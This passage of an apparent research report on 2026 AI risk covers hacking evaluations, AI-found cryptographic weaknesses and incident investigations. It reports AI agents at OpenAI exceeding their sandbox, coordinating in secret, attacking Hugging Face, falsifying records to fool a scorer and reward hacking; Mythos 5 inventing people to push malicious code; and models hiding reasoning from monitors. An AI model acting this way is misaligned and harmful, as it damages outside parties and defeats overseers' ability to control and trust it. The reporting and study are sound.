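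A published patch protects only the people who install it, and it can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of research on downloadable models, reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned fixes from six Firefox releases into working exploits before those fixes reached users. Slow updates are more dangerous when attackers have models like this.

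### How quickly others caught up

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. At least one rival, OpenAI, was already close. Its GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview, and AISI counted both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured.

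AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested later models on The Last Ones with the same limit of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), which makes the comparison fair. The later results come from their joint assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), last updated on 12 August.

| Model | Access | Complete takeovers in 10 attempts | Average progress, of 32 steps |
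|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Public, closed | 0 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview (April version) | Restricted | 3 | 22 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Open-weight | 1 | 17 |
| Best US models tested by August | Public, closed | 6 and 7 | 28.5 |

On this test, public models had overtaken the April version of Mythos Preview within about four months of its announcement. Four had completed the simulation, but the assessment doesn't name them, so some may be Anthropic's own, and the result can't show that "many" companies had caught up. The testers had also switched off the safeguards that ordinary customers face, and by August those filters were the main barrier between customers and this ability.

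Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got about as far as Opus 4.6 had five months earlier. It was still behind Mythos Preview, although the difference between one takeover and three is weak evidence by itself. If the two models were equally good and four of their twenty attempts succeeded, there would be about a 29% chance that Mythos Preview made at least three of the four. The average number of steps and the results from ExploitBench, a separate test on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, are better evidence. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the top US models averaged 76% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, which the best models managed for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

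Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November, 211 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, a version trained on the uncut data solved 90.5%, and Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. The 81% can't be compared directly with the American models' 76% on ExploitBench because the tasks are different, even though Kimi K3 scored almost the same on both tests. Moonshot says the new model remains behind the best closed ones. It improved a great deal on Kimi K3, but whether it matches Mythos Preview is an open question.

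Estimates of the usual lag vary with the test:

- On hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It warned that this did not predict how soon they would match Mythos Preview.
- On general ability, Epoch AI measured an average of four months since January 2026.
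- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, also used a general index, and found Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, as no better open-weight model had appeared.
- *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones, which developers cannot practise on.

Raschka measures the lag of open-weight models from the date a closed model becomes public, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. That method would exclude Mythos Preview, which was announced but not publicly released. Counting from its announcement gives a lag of at least 111 days, because Kimi K3, an open-weight model due for release by 27 July, had not caught up.

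### What holding the model back postponed

Anthropic withheld a strong hacking model from the public for some months, during which several dozen organisations, and later about 200, could use it to repair software that billions of people use. Restricting access may also have slowed imitators. A US official has accused Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's models, or training its own model on their answers. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3's hacking results lend this accusation some support. If the accusation is right, a model is harder to copy when few outsiders can query it.

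Withholding the model did not postpone the risks inside Anthropic, which began before the announcement. Employees had access, a thief could have copied the weights, and the worst incidents of misbehaviour had already happened. One company's restraint also could not delay the same ability elsewhere, and this limits what Moonshot achieved by weakening its own model. Moonshot reported that a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's in-house hacking test, higher than the weakened model. Nobody can recall either model, and such models can be very cheap to run. AISI estimated that one full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with an earlier DeepSeek model, though the DeepSeek model did not get nearly as far.

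The case partly supports the claim that danger follows the arrival of capabilities, because large companies began emergency repairs in response to an ability that only insiders could use, long before it could have shown up in productivity figures. It is weaker evidence about how likely a catastrophe was during those months, since the people with access were mostly defenders whom Anthropic had chosen. Most defenders had no access. In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, about a thousand times as many as were then in the programme.

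## The cryptographic weaknesses found with unreleased models

Unlike the mistakes in particular programs that organisations repaired through Project Glasswing, the weaknesses that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 cannot be patched. While testing other unreleased models "in recent months", each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and consulted it about what to make public. They did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

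Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line and check, through a digital signature, that a website or software update is genuine. Both uses depend on a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. RSA, the oldest widely used system, probably depends on how hard it is to factor large numbers, while elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a problem involving points on a curve. A shortcut for solving either problem would work against every system that relies on that problem, and the owners would have to replace the algorithm.

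Replacements already exist. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST published the first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand even quantum computers. The two companies report that the new standards use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's separate, theoretical results on lattices, the mathematical structures that the main new standards depend on, and remains confident in the standards.

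### A "significant threat" that is not immediate

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies had announced that unnamed American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

The NSA sounded more worried in its own notice that day, which *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) compares with the joint one. The agency told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It also said that the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, presented "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

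Both notices can be right. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda suggests the attack may be barely practical, so few organisations could afford to run it. The threat could then be immediate for a few valuable targets but not widespread. The NSA was also addressing people who need to keep secrets for unusually long. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes that the agency wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, whereas he won't mind who can read his Amazon purchases by then.

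Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery a day later. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in use. He saw no immediate threat. The NCSC's chief executive urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster, but recommended a measured approach for most others. The agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so its public confirmation is not fully independent.

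### Guessing which algorithms are affected

Outsiders have tried to identify the algorithms from the NSA's technical guidance. Valsorda noticed that the NSA tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than the large curves P-384 and P-521, but accepts RSA as a stopgap. He inferred that the common 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also expects the attack to run on ordinary computers, since the NSA reported no major advance in quantum hardware.

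The inference about the curves is plausible but far from certain. Matishak and Martin note that none of the algorithms on the NSA's list were approved for national security systems anyway, so the list may only restate old rules. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed. In *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai (2026) quotes him telling people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

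A weakness can make smaller keys breakable while leaving larger ones secure. The best publicly known general attack takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps against an *n*-bit elliptic curve, or 2^128 for a 256-bit one. If, as a hypothetical example, a new method took 2^(0.35*n*) steps, breaking the 256-bit curve would take about 2^90, which is hundreds of billions of times less work but still very expensive. Breaking a 384-bit curve would take about 2^134, more than the 256-bit curve required before. A weakness like this would fit both Valsorda's guess about cost and the NSA's tolerance of the larger curves.

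Nobody has reported an attack that uses the weaknesses. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to switch quickly. The companies' statement two days later didn't contradict them, because a mathematical weakness may be far from a working attack.

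### Mosca's inequality

Even a distant attack can create an urgent deadline. An adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once that becomes possible, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting it. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for whether the owners of data are too late. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years needed to migrate to new cryptography, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old kind. The data are at risk if

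*x* + *y* > *z*

The last message under the old algorithm goes out *y* years from now and must stay secret for another *x* years. If the algorithm is broken before then, an adversary can read the message while it still needs to be secret. If the break comes in *z* years, the owner must finish migrating within *z* − *x* years, and so must start within *z* − *x* − *y* years.

The table assumes that migration takes five years. Except for the NSA's 75 years, the figures are invented.

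| What needs protection | Years of secrecy (*x*) | Latest safe start, break in 10 years | Latest safe start, break in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures on software updates | 0 | 5 years from now | 3 years ago |
| A company's product plans | 4 | 1 year from now | 7 years ago |
| Medical records | 30 | 25 years ago | 33 years ago |
| State secrets | 75 | 70 years ago | 78 years ago |

The safe date has passed for both medical records and state secrets. Nothing can protect the messages that an adversary has already recorded, but migrating a year sooner keeps another year of messages out of the adversary's archive. The owners should therefore migrate as fast as they can, whether they expect the break in ten years or in two.

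An earlier break matters more to signatures than to encryption. A forger has to break the algorithm while computers still accept it, so recording old traffic doesn't help. An owner who needs five years to migrate could reasonably wait if the break is ten years away, but is already three years late if it is two years away. This is why Valsorda said that post-quantum authentication "went from a later thing to a now thing". Migrating authentication is also harder, because a system is open to forgery for as long as it trusts even one vulnerable key.

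Five years may be optimistic for the internet as a whole. Bellovin recounts on SMBlog that the NSA urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005. Ten years later, some partners and suppliers still hadn't switched, and the agency advised them not to spend much on doing so and to prepare for quantum-resistant algorithms instead. NIST then ran an open competition and didn't publish the first standards until 2024. A company that controls its own software can move much faster, but it must also deal with customers, suppliers and old equipment that nobody can update.

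### When the clock starts

People usually set *z* by forecasting when somebody will build a large enough quantum computer. Predictions vary widely, but building such a machine requires years of visible engineering, whereas a mathematical shortcut could be found without warning. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found had always existed, but now an AI system could help people find them. For this kind of break, *z* depends on when a hostile group gets a capable enough model or steals the findings, and on how long it then takes to build a working attack.

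That could be soon. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests a third could follow, although the companies have not said whether they found the same ones. Recent estimates put open-weight models about four to ten months behind the best closed ones. If a similar lag applied to this ability, the two-year case in the table would be more realistic than the ten-year one, unless turning the weakness into an attack proved very hard or expensive.

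Defenders were fortunate to learn of the weaknesses first. The companies say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release partly to give defenders time, and they note that not all AI laboratories are American. A hostile intelligence service that made the same discovery would have kept it secret and started reading encrypted messages. Anyone counting back from the announcement would then have used the wrong *z*, because the break would have happened before the announcement.

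Both companies are also restricting their own use of these abilities by adding safeguards to internal as well as commercial models so that they don't help develop new attacks. According to a report in The Information, quoted in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), OpenAI's chief research officer had recently told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. His warning covered models that only employees could use, which suggests he thought the danger began before public release.

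### Which deadlines moved

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now. They now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. Rushing a migration is expensive and takes engineers away from other work, so this change of plan is better evidence of concern than the statement. The models that found the weaknesses had not been released.

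Most of the other deadlines were older:

| Who must migrate | Deadline | When it was set |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of new US national security systems | 1 January 2027 | Before the warning |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | After the discoveries |
| Google | 2029 | Before the warning |
| US federal agencies, most important systems | 2030 for keys, 2031 for signatures | June 2026 |
| US federal agencies, everything else | 2035 | June 2026 |

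The federal dates come from Matishak and Martin's account of an executive order. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports instead that the order moved the final deadline from 2035 to 2030. Either way, worries about quantum computers had already brought some dates forward, so the AI discoveries did not cause those changes.

Governments became more insistent in December. NIST told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, and eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call. According to Valsorda, the NSA also relaxed its earlier advice against hybrid key agreement by accepting a method, already widely available, that combines a 256-bit curve with a post-quantum algorithm.

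A deadline of 2035 looks very late if the break is two years away. An agency that used all the time allowed would accept signatures that someone could forge for at least six years. The deadline makes sense only if the agency expects the old algorithms to stay unbroken until 2035, and for longer if they protect data that must stay secret after that.

### Markets reacted to the news

Bitcoin owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, so anyone who could forge these could take their money. Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* that bitcoin was at a two-year low as word of the NSA's warning spread, though other things may have contributed to the fall. Within hours of the warning, the owners of four wallets untouched since bitcoin's first year moved 50 coins each to more secure kinds of address, according to a CoinDesk report that Tsai quotes. At the price two days later, the 200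 coins were worth nearly $9 million.

The companies' statement on 5 December left open whether bitcoin's signatures were affected. According to The Rupture Brief (2026), bitcoin's price rose about 3% that day, from roughly $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but had lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

These were economic effects of news about a capability. They would not count as economic impact, because no one had forged a signature and no business had become more productive. Anthropic and OpenAI had found the weaknesses before the government's warning, and traders could react only once they heard the news.

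## The OpenAI test agents that broke into Hugging Face

Claude Mythos Preview and the models that found cryptographic weaknesses worried people mainly because of what someone might do with them. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. About 1,200 agents communicated without permission during an internal test of hacking ability, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the agents ran on a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

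Two long accounts of the incident came out on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI, and the other is by outside investigators at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the prototype and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells.

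### A hacking test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI switches off its usual filters for such tests to measure the most a model can do. It meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. It launched tens of thousands of agents in the runs that began on 7 July.

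Many of the tasks can't be done because the program's flaw gives an attacker no way in. The ExploitGym paper estimates that this is true of 30 to 40% of the programs. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to look for a way around the rules.

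OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents. It had also accidentally rewarded some cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got hold of the original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the prototype and found that agents had probed forbidden systems more and more often as training went on, before staff had a finished model to use.

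### Two months of warnings

The attack followed two months of smaller incidents, which OpenAI reconstructed afterwards:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message asking others for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | An internal team notices some of this at around the same time |
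| 26–27 June | Agents in ExploitGym take control of a shared internal service | Staff trace an alert to the test, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity makes the service crash | Staff discover the intrusion and rebuild the service |
| 7–8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and start a new message board | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | About 700 agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
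| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announces a break-in; OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | Agents take control of parts of OpenAI's research systems | A monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI finds the link, tells Hugging Face, stops the test and makes the incident public |

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble three times before the attack. In early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand that the agents had built a message board or why it mattered, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company did not learn its agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week afterward. By then, Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in without knowing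 who was behind it.

### What the agents were after

Within hours of finding one another on the new message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and passed, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the automated scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had not set up. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

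OpenAI describes the motive differently, saying the agents were trying to find solutions to the tasks. METR and Redwood rejected that description in a statement to Forlini. Their account better explains why the agents kept going after they could already produce every flag. In both accounts, the agents harmed an outside company while trying to pass a test.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined anyway, partly because the results might help everyone on the board and partly, the investigators think, because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances of completing their tasks.

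The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small and obvious tests. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human reviewers. The investigators could not rule out that they had missed more skilful attempts.

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits, to study about 1,300 transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators caught only later, and its summaries sometimes played down malicious behaviour.

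OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It could redact anything that was not public, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the prototype. The investigators could not run the prototype because OpenAI had locked it away. The inquiry excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The events on the message board are therefore fairly well documented, but the explanation of their causes comes mostly from OpenAI.

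### Damage and repairs

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and took some private data. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or products.

The attack began to fade on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day. The attack was probably a "deviation", the mildest of three grades on the loss-of-control scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, because people could contain it fairly easily once they knew about it. On 19 July, however, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of an internal service.

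OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and shut down the prototype. By 25 July it had ended all training and use of the model and models derived from it. It has since restricted its research systems' internet access and put several independent barriers around high-risk tests. Automated monitors now read the reasoning and actions of its most advanced models during training and testing. Previously, they mostly covered coding work by staff. OpenAI wants alerts to reach staff within 30 minutes, and wants staff to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

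According to OpenAI, this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident. An earlier monitor had also raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to the right test but let the test continue. The rule about pausing may therefore help more than the better monitors.

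### A capable system and a network path

The agents needed enough hacking skill and a route to the internet to harm Hugging Face, but they did not need customers. OpenAI believed it had closed that route. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach an internal service that had one. A rule that required safety tests only before release would not have covered the prototype, because OpenAI had no plans to release it.

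The test conditions still made an attack much more likely than in ordinary use. OpenAI had told the agents to hack something, turned off the filters, given some of them impossible tasks and let them work for a very long time. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked forbidden systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave the models the instructions and software its customers use.

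That result gives a rough idea of how much the setting can change *r*, the rate of harm per agent in the hazard model. If *r* is a hundred times higher inside the company, 20,000 test agents carry as much risk as 2 million agents used by customers for equally tempting work. The real difference could be larger, because few customers ask an agent to do anything like ExploitGym. It could also be smaller, because OpenAI measured it on one test after the incident.

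The model also assumes that agents act independently, but these agents did not. If each of 1,200 independent agents had a one in a thousand chance of attacking Hugging Face, we would expect one or two attackers. In July a few agents found a way in and told the others, and hundreds joined within hours. The number of attackers depended more on whether the agents could talk to one another than on how each would have behaved alone.

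An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol repeated an attack on Hugging Face that another agent had already carried out, so at least some of the necessary skill existed in a model that customers can buy. Customers get that model with filters, which would probably have blocked many of the steps. The prototype accounted for 95% of the attackers, but we would need to know how many agents of each kind OpenAI had launched to tell whether it was more dangerous.

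### A similar failure in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute had its own incident two weeks later. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models between 25 and 28 July. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%).

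In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. Its staff ended all the runs within an hour of an alert on 28 July, but some of the activity had started up to three days earlier.

The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access, as it usually did in such tests, and had turned off the developers' filters, so they did not have to break out. As in the OpenAI case, the task was very hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to think it was impossible without breaking the rules. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed. UK AISI concluded that harm may come from capable agents in research settings as well as from people who misuse public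 models.

It is a weak excuse that the model took the people for part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

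Anthropic had also missed incidents in its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. One case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, the month before that model's release, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

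### Agents inside four companies

METR had been looking for this kind of danger before the summer. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and described how it used and monitored AI. METR ran its own tests and wrote each company a private report before publishing its joint findings. It assessed companies rather than individual models so that it could repeat the assessment at regular intervals instead of waiting for a model release.

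METR examined whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It asked about the agents' means (what harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether safeguards would stop them). METR judged that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected them to become much better at this within months.

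The July incident fits that judgement fairly well. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so they were not a rogue deployment from the start, but they pursued their own projects for days without its knowledge. The activity died down when their runs ended. But these agents were trying to pass a test, and most had no particular reason to keep running afterwards, so we can infer little about how hard it would be to remove agents that were determined to stay.

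The companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could withdraw without the public finding out, until it had approved the use of its confidential information. A company with alarming results could therefore have left, which would make the published findings too reassuring. The companies could also remove confidential details, though they could not veto the joint report. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to its conclusions, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. Even so, METR did not find that the four companies could rule out small rogue deployments.

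### When limited ability is the main protection

Anthropic assessed a similar danger in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report argues that the models the company had on 15 July, including an unreleased one slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on harmful goals. The argument starts with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without detection. Anthropic also considers a catastrophe less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside the company.

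In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right about the level of risk but were much less convinced by its reasons. They judged the risk low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

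Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to block publication but removed nothing. METR later had much more access for a separate assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

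A simple formula shows why the reason for the low risk matters. The probability that a company's own agents cause a catastrophe is roughly

*P* = *m* × *a* × *s*

where *m* is the probability that they are able to, *a* the probability that they try if they are able, and *s* the probability that the safeguards fail if they try. These correspond to METR's means, motive and opportunity. The figures below are invented.

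| Case | Able (*m*) | Try (*a*) | Safeguards fail (*s*) | Catastrophe (*P*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, weak safeguards | 1% | 10% | 50% | 0.05% |
| More capable model, weak safeguards | 60% | 10% | 50% | 3% |
| More capable model, strong safeguards | 60% | 10% | 1% | 0.06% |

The more capable model multiplies the risk by 60 if safeguards are weak, but hardly changes it if they are strong. The increase comes when the company starts running the new model on its own network, even if it never sells the model. The timing of the danger therefore depends on capability until someone can show that *a* or *s* is small.

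The table probably understates the risk from the new model, because it leaves *s* unchanged. A more capable model should also be better at getting past safeguards and avoiding monitors, so *m* and *s* would rise together. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that its models' abilities and inclinations might both change suddenly as the models get larger. If they do, an assessment that was right on 15 July could be wrong about the next model a few weeks later.

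### Models that stay inside the company

By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates (Mills, 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*). They said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, or even impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

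The sources are anonymous, and "many" employees could mean a small share of two large companies. But their account agrees with METR's expectation in the spring that agents would become harder to contain. The sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. The monitors OpenAI introduced after July depend partly on reading a model's reasoning, so if this is common, they will become less reliable as OpenAI's models improve.

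Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would prevent customers from misusing them, but the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was already an internal model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

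Slower releases would also delay adoption and any effect on productivity. Economic statistics would then reflect only the weaker models that customers could buy, and would become a worse guide to what the strongest models could do.

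## AI research automated inside a single company

A company that keeps its strongest model for internal use can use it to help build the next one. If the model speeds up research, its successor arrives sooner and may speed up research further, before customers have used either model. The company's abilities can then rise quickly while the rest of the economy works with older models.

In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI systems do most of the work of designing and training their successors. AI starts to speed up its own development well before that point. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly for not accounting for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially without fully automating it.

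### A fixed delay hides more progress

Suppose a company measures progress in "old months", each the amount of improvement its researchers made per month before AI helped them. It releases each model six months after finishing it, and other firms start using the model routinely two years after it is finished. Research runs at the old speed until the end of 2026, at 1.5 times the old speed in 2027 and at three times the old speed in 2028. These figures are invented.

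| Date | Research speed in the year before | Best internal model (old months) | Best public model (old months) | Public models behind by | Models in routine use behind by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 1 | 0 | −6 | 6 | 24 |
| 1 January 2028 | 1.5 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 30 |
| 1 January 2029 | 3 | 54 | 36 | 18 | 54 |

The release delay hides three times as much progress as before, even though its length hasn't changed. With a steady speed-up of *s* and a delay of *d* months, the gap is *s* × *d* months of progress at the old pace. To keep the gap at six such months in 2028, the company would have to release each model after two months instead of six, which would leave testers a third of the time to examine it.

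Faster research also shortens the adaptation buffer. If a rival is 12 months behind at the old pace of research and also triples its speed, it reaches the leader's present abilities in four months instead of a year.

The table takes the speed-ups as given, but if AI progress speeds up AI research, they depend on earlier progress. Suppose each step of progress, equal to 12 months at the old pace, multiplies research speed by *k*. New ideas also get harder to find, so suppose each step requires *c* times as much research as the one before. Each step then takes *c*/*k* times as long as the previous one. If *k* is 2 and *c* is 1.5, the steps take 12 months, 9 months and then just under 7, and progress keeps accelerating. If *c* is also 2, every step takes 12 months, even though the researchers work faster each time.

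### Compute, slow experiments and judgment

AI speeds up some parts of research much more than others. If it makes a fraction *f* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

If half of research work is programming and AI makes programming ten times faster, research speeds up by a factor of about 1.8. Even instant programming would only double the speed of research. To reach the factor of three in the table, AI has to speed up more than two-thirds of the work, which probably includes choosing experiments and interpreting them. A team with poor judgment could run ten times as many experiments and learn little from them.

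Some experiments also take weeks of computing time, and a company has a limited number of chips. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model to estimate how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress.

In Cotra's model, capabilities grow because companies use more training compute and find better methods. If compute grows at rate *g* and methods improve at rate *m*, total progress is *g* + *m*. Doubling total progress without adding compute any faster requires methods to improve at the rate *g* + 2*m*, which is 2 + *g*/*m* times the old rate. If *g* is between half of *m* and equal to *m*, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how large the speed-up is and how much of it is due to AI.

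Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, making overall progress two to three times faster requires research labour to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. If computing power matters twice as much as labour, the requirement is the cube, or 8 to 27 times. Cotra settles on about 10 times, because ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. A claim that overall progress will double therefore implies that research labour will speed up by much more than two times.

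### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

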